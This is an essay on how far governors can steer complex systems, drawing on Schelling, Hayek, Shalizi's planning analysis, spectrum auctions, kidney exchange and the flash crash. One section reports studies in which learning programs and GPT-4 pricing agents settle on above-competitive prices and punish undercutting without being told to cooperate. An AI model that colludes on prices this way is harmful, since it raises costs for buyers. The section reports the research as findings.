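# Can Platforms, Markets and AI Development Be Governed on Purpose?

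## What it means to govern a system on purpose

Governance means getting many people to act in some orderly way, whether through laws, prices, technical standards, persuasion or force. People build and run large systems such as housing markets, railway networks, social media platforms and the worldwide effort to develop advanced AI, yet prices, traffic jams and political polarization often come out in ways that none of them chose. Political scientists, economists and engineers have long argued over how far anyone can set such results deliberately. Loose vocabulary has made this argument harder to settle. In *Governance of complex systems* (2015), the sociologists Weyer, Adelt and Hoffmann reviewed some twenty years of research and found little agreement even on what "governance" and "control" mean.

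### Basic terms

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, rules and machines so closely connected that nobody can explain or change one of them alone. *For the love of complexity* (Gerrits, 2016) gives the example of the ICE-4, a German high-speed train. Its cab has its shape partly because European rules require it to absorb energy in a collision. Safety authorities, operators, manufacturers and the European Commission negotiated those rules, trading weight against speed and safety against cost. The doors have to fit wheelchairs, whose dimensions 24 countries agreed on in 1980. An engineer who wanted to change the design would have to reopen several negotiations.

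A *system-level outcome* is a property of a whole system, such as the punctuality rate of a transport network. An *emergent outcome* is a system-level outcome that arises from many separate actions and that no participant chose. For example, a traffic jam forms when many drivers try to get through at once, though none of them wants a jam.

A *governor* is any person or body that tries to move a system-level outcome on purpose, such as a state, the owner of a platform or a standards committee, whether or not it succeeds. Weyer and colleagues define control in the same way, as intentional intervention aimed at producing intended effects, even if those effects don't occur. A *lever* is something a governor can change directly, such as a law or a tax. Fuel duty is a lever, but carbon emissions from transport are not, because a government can't set them directly. Governing large systems is difficult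 mostly because governors have to take what Weyer and colleagues call a "detour". A government that wants lower emissions has to change the situation in which travellers choose. The travellers then respond as they see fit, and the sector's emissions are the sum of their responses.

*Feedback* is the effect of a system's output on its own later inputs. It can damp a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room, or amplify it, as when depositors rush to a bank because others are. *Persistence* is the continuation of an effect after its cause has gone. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the examples of typewriter keyboards and the pitch of screws, where everyone keeps to the old standard because everyone else does, even if a better one exists.

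### Schelling's neighbourhoods

*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) presents a model of emergence that a reader can run with coins and paper. Schelling wanted to know how far individual choices about where to live could separate two groups, with nobody organizing it.

The simplest version is a line of 70 households, 35 of each kind, in random order. Each household wants at least four of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of its own kind. In Schelling's random line, 26 households start out discontented. They take turns, from left to right, and each moves to the nearest spot where half the neighbours match. Every move also changes the neighbourhoods the household leaves and enters, so the first round leaves eight households newly discontented. After a second round everyone is content. The line then consists of six solid blocks of about twelve households each.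 Thirty of the 70 households have no neighbour of the other kind, and 81.5% of neighbours are alike, although nobody asked for more than 50%.

Strict alternation along the line would also have satisfied everybody, and it would have been fully mixed. Households did not reach that arrangement because they moved one at a time and each considered only its own surroundings.

Schelling then used a board of 13 by 16 squares with 138 counters, each representing a household whose neighbours were whoever occupied the eight surrounding squares. Each household again wanted at least half its neighbours to be like itself. At the start, like neighbours made up 53% of the average household's neighbours in one group and 46% in the other. Once everyone had settled, the figures were about 83% and 80%, and the share of households with no unlike neighbour had risen from roughly 10% to 40%. Moving the discontented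 households in a different order produced a different map that was even more divided. The order of moves affected who lived where much more than it affected whether the two groups separated.

A household that wants half its neighbours to be alike is refusing to be outnumbered. Schelling also tested households willing to be a local minority, and the results depended on how he defined their demand. When each household wanted about a third of its neighbours to be alike, the separation was slight, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike. When each wanted at least three like households in the eight surrounding squares, just over 75% of neighbours were alike. But about three squares in ten were empty, so a typical household had only five or six neighbours, and three of its own kind was already about half. A computer version on an MIT page better demonstrates how a tolerant population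 can end up segregated. Its residents want only 30% of their neighbours to be alike, but end up with 70% on average. Unhappy residents there jump to new places instead of taking the nearest one that suits them, which may explain part of the gap with Schelling's result for a third.

Schelling found that separation rises steeply as the share of like neighbours each household demands goes from about 35% to 50%. A higher demand makes more households discontented at the start. It also sends each mover to a place with more of its own kind, and each move then unsettles more households that had been content, which is amplifying feedback. A governor who could persuade every household to lower its demand from a half to a third before the moving began would therefore get a far more mixed map. Persuading them to enjoy mixture without lowering the minimum they demand would not reduce separation. In the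 line model, households that want a few unlike neighbours but will not be outnumbered move towards the edge of their own block and never cross it, so the blocks stay where they are.

Separation also persists because only discontented households move. Once the groups have separated, every household is content, so none would move even if they all became willing to accept fewer neighbors of their own group. Where two groups live wholly apart, a household that would not mind being one of several newcomers will still not move first, though several households could move together. Schelling thought that income differences might start a separation that would continue after those differences had disappeared.

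Schelling's model does not establish how any real city became segregated. Schelling left out organized discrimination and sorting by income, and granted that both might matter more for civil rights and social equity than the mechanism he modeled. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online research note, calls the model beautiful but irrelevant to the origins of racial segregation in America. That may be too strong, since individual choices can sustain a pattern that law and organized exclusion began. Residents of a segregated city may not have wanted segregation, but someone may still have arranged it, even if uncoordinated choices could have produced the same pattern. Finding out what happened requires looking at who made which changes.

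### Merton on unanticipated consequences

In his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton dealt with people who, unlike Schelling's households, are trying to govern something. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences*, this was the first full analysis of the subject. Merton was mainly interested in organized action, because organizations tend to write down their purposes, and an observer can then compare the results with them.

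Merton gave five reasons why purposeful action may not turn out as intended. People act in ignorance, since finding out more takes time and effort that they need for other things. They also make errors, often by repeating what worked last time even though circumstances have changed. Sometimes they want an immediate result so badly that they ignore later consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Sometimes they act from basic values and consider the consequences irrelevant, even when those consequences later weaken the values. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift as religious duties produced wealth, which then weakened religious discipline. Lastly, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Marx's forecast that workers would grow more miserable helped spur them to organize, which helped prevent that misery.

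Better information remedies ignorance and error. It does much less about the other three, and a forecast may fail because people believe it. In *Problem ‘structure’ and policy ‘design’ as verbs*, Schweizer, Comeau and colleagues describe a related difficulty with what planners call wicked problems, meaning undesired emergent outcomes such as poverty or climate change. An intervention alters the system it was meant to steady, so a second attempt never starts from the same place as the first. They recommend learning from small trials before making any large commitment. This is sensible advice for many policies, but Schelling's model shows its limits, since a governor who moves five households learns very little about what happens when five hundred start reacting to one another.

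Unintended effects are not always unanticipated, though later writers often treat the two words as the same. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects but usually knows about them. A government that foresees harm, dislikes it and goes ahead anyway has likewise made a choice for which people can hold it to account. Unintended effects are also not always bad. Econlib's *the valence of unintended consequences* recounts the economist Albert Hirschman's reply that purposive action backfires only occasionally and that many of its side effects are welcome. Merton's list explains how action can miss its aim but includes no estimate of how often that happens.

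### Four levels of aim

Much of the confusion about whether governing "works" comes from people having different targets in mind. A governor may try to influence one participant's actions, the rules, an outcome across the whole system, or the system's long-run direction, and may succeed at one of these without succeeding at the next.

European railways show the gaps. For decades each country had its own signalling and safety systems, and the European Union backed a common standard so that trains could run across borders. Companies such as Siemens, Alstom and Thales helped to develop it, but getting it into general use was difficult because national governments responded coolly. According to Gerrits, much of their support depended on money, and from 2007 to 2016 the Union set aside about 800 million euros to encourage adoption. Even where governments adopted the standard, it did not always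 produce the intended outcome. Belgium and the Netherlands both adopted it but bought equipment from different manufacturers, and the two sets did not work together. Making trains run smoothly across the border took several more years and more investment.

A rule can fail even when everyone complies with it. In 1692 the philosopher John Locke opposed a bill meant to help borrowers by cutting England's maximum legal interest rate from 6% to 4%. According to Econlib's summary, he argued that lenders who obeyed would lend less, and that borrowers would bear the cost of getting around the law. He was predicting, without measurements, but he distinguished compliance from success, which many later evaluations have not done. Weyer and colleagues complain that governance researchers tend to evaluate an institution's design and assume its effects instead of measuring what a particular intervention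 did.

The last gap is between an outcome on a given date and the direction of the system over time. Schelling compared American census maps ten years apart and remarked that it was nearly impossible to find a mixed neighbourhood that would stay mixed long enough for a resident to pay off the house. A city that met an integration target in a census year might have been moving from one extreme to the other.

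### Three tests of steering

Suppose a governor has pulled a lever. Three questions decide whether this amounts to steering.

One question is whether a policy changed what would have happened anyway. Bavaria subsidized regional clusters of high-technology firms, and their measured innovative capacity rose by 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points over roughly a decade. Gerrits counts this as a policy that did what its makers expected, but also cites a review of many studies which concluded that firms would have made most of their research investments without subsidies. A rise after a policy is weak evidence that the policy worked unless someone has estimated how large the rise would have been without it.

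Another question is whether the outcome moved in the intended direction. Locke objected that the interest cap would change the credit market but leave borrowers worse off.

The remaining test is whether the change lasts without defeating its own purpose. China adopted its one-child policy to slow population growth and so promote national development. How much the policy lowered births is disputed, because fertility had already fallen steeply in the 1970s. Many couples who could have only one child made sure it was a son, and by 2010 official figures showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls. The head of the national family planning commission warned that the imbalance would harm the country's long-term development, which the policy was supposed to promote.

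Some levers do far better on this test. Schelling mentions daylight saving time, which shifts a whole population's mornings at once simply by changing the clocks. The change holds because everyone wants to keep the same hours as everyone else. The same kind of feedback makes an old screw thread hard to replace. Whether the shift saves fuel, its original justification, is a separate question that belongs under the test of direction.

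The Chinese case also shows that deliberate decisions can produce an outcome nobody planned. The government intended to reduce births, and families made millions of deliberate choices to have sons, but nobody set out to create the shortage of women that resulted. Identifying a decision-maker behind an event therefore does not show that anyone controlled the outcome. Nor does the absence of a plan show that the outcome was beyond control, since someone may have had a way to change it and not used it.

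### Four accounts of how far steering can go

Four accounts differ on how often those who govern large systems can pass these tests. In the account of unplanned order, developed mainly by the economist Friedrich Hayek, large systems draw on scattered knowledge that no governor could gather, and attempts to direct them from above mostly do damage. In the account of competition, anyone who holds back loses to a rival who does not, so human choice hardly alters the course of technology. This view is called technological determinism. In a third account, owners and lawmakers decide, since particular people design the platforms and write the rules, and they could have chosen differently. In the account of partial steering, governors have real influence within limits. Many of its supporters favour what political scientists call polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres of decision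 share the work and no centre is in charge of the others.

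## The case for unplanned order, and the evidence from markets

Supporters of unplanned order claim that many useful institutions, including language, money and markets, grew out of the actions of people who did not intend to create them. They also claim that anyone who tries to direct such an institution will lack knowledge that its participants have. A person could accept either claim without the other. For example, money might have begun by accident, and a central bank might still be able to run it well.

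### Institutions without designers

In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, wrote that a nation's institutions are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He thought that people try to remove some inconvenience or gain an immediate advantage, and arrive at ends that none of them had imagined. Adam Smith applied the idea to trade in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A merchant who invests at home because it feels safer also adds to the country's output, though this was "no part of his intention". Smith still supported some government intervention in markets, such as a legal ceiling on interest rates set a little above the ordinary market rate.

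In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Carl Menger explained how money could arise without anyone planning it. He asked why people trade useful goods for metal disks that seem useless in themselves. Most writers since Plato and Aristotle had answered that a law or a general agreement established the practice. Menger objected that such an important event would have left records in many countries, and that there were none.

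Menger began with barter. Suppose Anna wants Ben's cloth, Ben wants Clara's grain and Clara wants Anna's pots. No two of them can strike a bargain. But goods differ in what Menger called saleableness, which is how easily an owner can sell them at any moment without taking a loss. Someone who has to sell corn in a hurry loses a few pence, while the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may lose a great deal. So a trader with slow-selling goods does well to swap them for goods that sell quickly, even if he has no use for those, and then trade them for what he wants. The shrewdest traders do this first, and others copy them after seeing them prosper. Each person who starts to accept a good makes it easier for others to trade away, and this amplifying feedback ends with everybody accepting the same few goods. In most places these were precious metals, because they keep well,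 divide easily and are cheap to move for their value.

Menger thought traders started using money first, and governments then improved it by issuing coins of fixed weight and fineness and deciding which metals counted as legal payment.

Anthropologists dispute this history. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's summary of their case, scholars made up the barter examples, and archaeological records suggest that people kept accounts in abstract units, on Mesopotamian clay tablets or knotted Inca strings, before they exchanged tokens. Science News' *Conflict reigns over the history and origins of money* describes research suggesting that money appeared independently in many parts of the world and for different reasons. Menger's critics cite missing records as evidence against barter, just as he had cited them against the legal theory. Like Schelling's model of segregation, Menger's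 model shows only that the outcome could arise without a plan.

### Hayek's tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument mostly about governing, Friedrich Hayek asked what problem an economy has to solve. If a single mind knew everybody's preferences, every resource and every technique, logic would determine the best use of resources. Nobody has all that knowledge, because it is scattered among people such as the shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty or the manager who knows of an idle machine.

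Suppose, in Hayek's example, that a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a tin mine closes. The few people who know about it compete for the remaining supply, and the price goes up. A manufacturer on another continent sees only the higher price, but doesn't need to know the cause, because the right response to either event is to use less tin. Some manufacturers switch to another material, which raises the price of that material, so its users economize too, and some of them look for substitutes. In the end tens of thousands of people are saving tin, though perhaps only a handful know why and nobody has ordered them to. Hayek thought it remarkable that people "move in the right direction" at all, though he did not expect the result to be perfect.

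A planner who wanted to replace this process could lack computing power or knowledge, and later writers have often treated these as the same problem. A planner who lacks computing power has all the data but no machine fast enough to find the best plan, and engineers can reduce that shortage. Hayek argued in 1945 that the planner would never have the data. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision in a particular case may depend on those differences. Some facts are out of date before a report reaches the planner. People also can't put some of what they know into words, such as how to judge by feel that a machine is about to fail. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later named this *tacit knowledge*. Other knowledge doesn't exist until someone needs it. For example, few firms work out how little tin they could manage with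 until tin gets expensive.

Hayek's shipping example is weaker than it was, because sensors and booking systems can now report a ship's empty space within seconds. The points about tacit knowledge and about knowledge that people produce only in response to a high price have weakened much less.

Governments intervened in the real tin market more than the example suggests. The main producing countries began restricting exports by agreement in 1931, and from 1956 an International Tin Council bought and sold tin to keep the price within a band. It succeeded for long periods, but the high price encouraged producers outside the agreement, such as Brazil, and led makers of drinks cans to use aluminium. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, owing about £900 million. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price roughly halved. The council had moved the price in the direction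 it wanted, but the substitutions Hayek had described then undid the change.

### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek was joining a debate that began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owned all factories and land, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Officials choosing between a railway and a power station could list the steel and labour each would need, but they would have no common unit for comparing the costs. Hayek recalled that this argument met "a howl of derision".

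The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, gave the most serious answer in 1936 and 1937. He kept real markets for consumer goods and labour, but a central planning board would set the prices of machines, materials and land. The board would tell the managers of state firms to produce as cheaply as possible and to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. It would raise a price if there was a shortage and lower it if goods piled up. The board would therefore find the right prices by trial and error, as Lange thought markets do, without having to solve any equations.

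Hayek replied in 1940 that a board revising its prices at intervals would always lag behind events, and could hardly list a price for each piece of made-to-order machinery. His better point was that Lange's instruction to produce as cheaply as possible assumed managers already knew the lowest cost, which firms in a competitive industry discover when a rival undercuts them.

No country adopted Lange's scheme as he described it. Soviet planners mostly set quantities instead, so Soviet shortages count against that method more than against Lange's. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the simultaneous equations in less than a second. This answered Hayek's objection from the 1930s about the number of equations, but not his 1945 objection.

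### Computing the plan

Lange's guess of less than a second was far too hopeful. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), works out what the calculation would involve using *linear programming*, the method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning. Linear programming finds the quantities that maximize a weighted total within a set of limits, assuming that doubling an activity doubles both what it uses and what it yields.

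Suppose a planner must choose n quantities subject to m limits, and will accept an error of size ε. The best guarantee Shalizi could cite was that this takes a number of steps proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε). If the limits grow in proportion to the quantities, the number of steps rises roughly as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Good software in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take about a thousand years.

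Shalizi argued against several ways around the difficulty of computing a plan. Accepting a rougher answer reduces the computation very little, because the amount required depends on the tolerated error only through its logarithm. Calculating only the prices, as followers of Kantorovich hoped to do, is as hard as calculating the whole plan. The planners could split the economy into pieces and solve each one separately, but each piece would then be much like a firm, and the mismatches between pieces would be much like the disorder of a market.

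The thousand-year estimate depends heavily on one formula. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.37. With that exponent and the same starting point of one second, the wait falls from a thousand years to about five months. That figure is only a calculation from the exponent, since the method relies on ways of multiplying matrices that are too cumbersome for real machines. The formula also gives an upper limit on the time needed in the hardest possible case, and hard cases can be rare. In 1972 mathematicians proved that the simplex method, the oldest way of solving linear programs, could take exponentially long. Yet the mathematician Sophie Huiberts said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) that "nobody's seen it not be fast". Shalizi considered whether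 economic problems might be easier than the worst case, and answered that an economy cannot be cut into independent parts because everything needs labour. Economic problems could still have other kinds of structure that make them easier to solve.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves a famous problem about linear programming, the ninth on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of great open problems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier guarantees were *weakly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

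For a planner, this removes the part of the computing time that depends on precision, which Shalizi had already found to be small. It doesn't limit the power of n. An algorithm that took n^1000 steps would also count as polynomial, and the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, warns against calling such an algorithm good. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes a second OpenAI result from the same day, on shapes with many flat sides whose corners lie extremely far apart. It implies that the textbook simplex method cannot be fast in every case. Huiberts thinks this matters little in practice, because the smallest such shape has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and working software already departs from the textbook method.

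Even unlimited computing power would not answer most of Shalizi's other objections. Planners need a weight for every good in each place, and perhaps at each date, to determine how many towels a nappy is worth, for example. Citizens can't vote on billions of such trade-offs. If they vote on a summary, officials have to fill in the details, which are value judgments as much as the summary is. A dictator would have no opinion on most of the trade-offs, a problem Shalizi connects to the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. Factory managers also lie about what they can produce. Finally, many activities have fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, burns much the same fuel half empty or full. Fixed costs violate the assumption that doubling an activity doubles its inputs, and no general method solves large planning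 problems quickly without that assumption.

Shalizi did not think this vindicated free markets. The theorems that competitive markets are efficient also fail when there are fixed costs, and markets weigh people's needs by how much money they can spend. Managers' orders, rather than prices, coordinate much of a capitalist economy. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who remarked in 1991 that a visitor from Mars would see mostly large organizations, with market transactions as thin lines between them. Shalizi thinks planning works inside these organizations because profit gives each firm one simple thing to maximize. So Hayek's argument is strong against a single plan for everything, but much weaker against planning in a limited domain with an agreed aim and good data.

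### Polanyi's reply

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi, Michael's brother, attacked the historical claim. He argued that Parliament deliberately created Britain's national markets in labour, money and grain. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. The Poor Law of 1834 restricted relief outside the workhouse, which pushed the poor to look for wages. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 tied new banknotes to gold, and the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 opened the country to foreign grain. These measures required more officials and more enforcement. The reaction against them, in factory acts and public health laws, came piecemeal from politicians of every party as particular harms appeared.

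Polanyi was right that legislators deliberately built much of the framework. But people had traded for thousands of years before 1834, as he knew, so the British case doesn't contradict Menger's account of how exchange began. It is also a weaker objection to Hayek than it may seem, because Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom*, published in the same year, that competition needs a carefully thought-out legal framework. Both men thought markets depend on law, but they disagreed about how much legislators can know when they write it. Economists have since tested this by designing markets from scratch.

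### Radio licences and kidneys

For decades the US government gave away radio licences, first through hearings and later by lottery. One group that won a mobile phone licence for Cape Cod soon sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a design by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee.

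A licence for one city is worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring ones. If the government sells licences one at a time, bidders have to guess what they will win later. The economists therefore offered all the licences at once, in rounds, showed the standing bids, and kept every licence open until bidding had stopped on all of them. Everyone would then prefer to wait and watch the others, so they added a rule that a company that stops bidding loses its right to bid later. The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten licences, and a larger one that ended in March 1995 raised more than $7 billion.

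The spectrum was valuable however it was sold, so revenue alone doesn't prove that the design mattered. A better comparison comes from 2000, when European governments sold similar licences for third-generation mobile phones. By the economist Paul Klemperer's figures, Britain raised about 650 euros per inhabitant, the Netherlands 170 and Switzerland 20. Britain had four established operators and offered five licences, so at least one had to go to a newcomer, and thirteen companies bid. The Dutch held a similar auction but had five established operators for five licences, which gave newcomers little reason to bid. The Swiss let companies combine at the last moment, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four, the same as the number of licences. Investors were also becoming less enthusiastic about telecoms that year, but Germany raised 615 euros per inhabitant a month after the Dutch sale,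 so timing explains only part of the gap.

Bidders also found uses for the rules that the designers hadn't thought of. In an American auction of 1996–97, US West and a smaller firm called McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West suddenly offered $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod took the last three digits as a warning and gave up on Rochester. The FCC later made companies choose their bids from a menu. Its attempt to help small businesses by letting them pay in instalments failed more expensively. The largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion and went bankrupt, and much of its spectrum lay idle while lawyers argued over the licences until a Supreme Court ruling in 2003.

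Kidney exchange has no prices because American law forbids paying for organs. Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type does not match. Two such pairs can sometimes swap donors. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for finding the best set of swaps among many pairs, then worked with surgeons in New England to set up a clearing house.

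Donors can change their minds, so surgeons had to do all the operations in a kidney swap at the same time, which kept swaps small. A chain that starts with a volunteer who wants nothing in return removes the need for simultaneous operations. Each patient-donor pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so if somebody backs out, no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The surgeon Michael Rees and colleagues reported in 2009 on a chain of ten transplants spread over eight months. American hospitals carried out a handful of exchange transplants in 2000 and more than a thousand a year by 2019.

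Central planning works for kidney exchange, where a computer gathers the data and picks the matches. It suits the task because doctors can write down most of what matters, such as blood types and antibodies, and nearly everyone agrees that more transplants are better. But the planners do not get all the data. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that hospitals arranged most exchanges among their own patients instead of sending them to the national programmes. They estimated that fixing this could raise the number of transplants by 30 to 63 percent. Shalizi's worry about managers who hide what they have applies to hospitals too.

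### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest that day. The two federal agencies that supervise securities and futures markets reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume,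 so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Prices in the futures market fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return, and the futures price began to recover. Many individual shares were still falling because firms that normally stood ready to buy had switched off their systems. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes before, some at a penny a share.

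People disagree about how much the selling program contributed. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But no account of the crash describes it as planned. The fund company wanted to reduce its risk, and the traders wanted to avoid holding contracts overnight or even for a minute.

Regulators responded by limiting how far each share's price could move. Since 2013, trades in most large companies' shares have had to stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The limits have made trades at a penny, like those in 2010, much harder. On 24 August 2015, however, prices opened sharply lower and the rule triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the pauses were in funds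 that hold baskets of shares. Dealers couldn't tell what the baskets were worth because trading in some of the shares had stopped, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

### Prices that software keeps high

In the flash crash, trading programs made prices useless for a few minutes. Pricing software might distort them for longer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello used simple learning programs to set prices for rival simulated firms. Each program chose a price every round, received data on the resulting profit, and gradually shifted towards prices that had been profitable. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to send messages.

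The researchers measured success as (π − πN) / (πM − πN), where π is the average profit the programs ended up with, πN is the profit under ordinary competition and πM is what a monopoly would earn. Zero means full competition and one means monopoly. Two programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the baseline settings, two programs reached 0.85, three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. To find out how the programs kept prices up, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and then both raised their prices again over several rounds. Cartels punish cheating in the same way, but neither program had been given a rule to do so.

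The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach that result, in a simulated market where nothing else changed, so it may have little bearing on real shops. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as how often they changed them in a day. In the 2020 version of their study, stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby raised their margins by about 9%, while stations without competitors did not raise them. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and hardly at all if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption. Inferring adoption from behaviour is a real weakness of the study.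 Better cost management alone is an unlikely explanation for the higher margins, though, because it would have helped isolated stations as well.

Language models can arrive at high prices without the long training. In a 2024 study, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of pricing agents built on GPT-4, then a leading model, compete over 300 rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected these prices. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A company could therefore raise its prices by using a phrase in the instructions whose effect nobody there had considered.

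This creates a problem for Hayek's tin example. He thought it an advantage that tin users need not know why the price has gone up. They should use less tin if a mine has closed, but if the price rose because sellers' software stopped competing, there is as much tin as before and economizing is wasted effort. Because the price looks the same in both cases, buyers who see only the price cannot tell which has happened, and someone else has to find out.

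### What the designers controlled

The people who designed these markets firmly controlled what they could write into a rule, such as what a licence covers, who may bid and when trading stops. They strongly influenced how many companies took part and how hard those companies competed, as the British and Swiss sales show, but this depended on guessing correctly how companies would respond. They had least control over strategies that participants worked out among themselves, like the bids ending in 378, and usually learned of these afterwards. The menu of bids and the limits on share prices were both introduced to fix problems that had already appeared.

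The auction designs that worked were also consistent with Hayek's point about knowledge. The FCC didn't have to find out what a Boston licence was worth to each telephone company, because it wrote rules under which the companies revealed this by bidding. Under the instalment plan, however, the government had to judge which small businesses could pay, and did so badly.

Similar rules may work on pricing software. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest simulated an online marketplace whose owner shows sellers to more shoppers if they cut their prices. Shoppers gained even when learning programs set the prices, but the largest gains could require the owner to consider sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally. The simulated owner can apply these rules without knowing the right price of anything, but it needs a reason to want low prices.

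## The case that competition sets the course of technology, and the record of restraint

Hayek valued competition because it brings out knowledge that no planner could gather, while technological determinists see it as a force that takes choices away from people. If the determinists are right, laws and treaties can delay a technology but never prevent it. History offers some evidence on this claim, because states have tried to hold back several technologies, from spinning machines to nuclear weapons.

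### Ellul and the one best way

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the classic account of technology developing under its own power in a 1954 book, published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. He wrote about *technique*, meaning any rational method for reaching a goal as efficiently as current knowledge allows. Lathes, army supply systems and advertising campaigns are all techniques in this sense.

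Ellul thought that technique advances automatically, according to *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology. Once somebody has measured which method works best, every organization adopts it, and the person who seems to choose it merely records the measurement. Technique also drives its own growth, because thousands of people make small improvements, and each one can combine with others or cause a problem that takes more technique to solve. Cars, for example, caused congestion and accidents, and engineers responded by building motorways. Ellul concluded that technical progress within a society is irreversible unless the society collapses. He knew that companies sometimes hold back inventions until their old machines have paid for themselves, but he expected this restraint to fail.

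But which method is "best" depends on what people decide to count against it. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90%, which no ordinary car could then do. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, because the law had made dirty engines useless to manufacturers, however well they ran. Ellul could have answered that Congress merely replaced one technique with another, but then his theory is compatible with lawmakers getting what they asked for. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, treat autonomy and determinism as separate theses in Ellul's work. The distinction is useful because a technology could shape a society deeply even if people had freely chosen it.

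### Competition as the cause

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a cause for what Ellul had described. He discussed it again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. By then he was working on safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Dafoe first separated several claims that critics tend to lump together as determinism. The modest ones leave room for choice, at least early on. One is that builders can put political aims into objects, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach rioters. Another is that large investments create *technological momentum*, which makes a spread-out American city hard to run without cars, whatever its residents now prefer. A third is that societies may drift from one unforeseen side effect to the next. A bolder claim is that long-run trends, such as rising energy use and faster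 transport, continue regardless of what people intend.

Dafoe argued that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology, in reply to opponents of determinism who used to say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. A group can ignore an invention until a rival uses it, but then has to adopt it too or lose territory, customers and resources. After a few centuries, the surviving ways of life are mostly those that made use of the invention.

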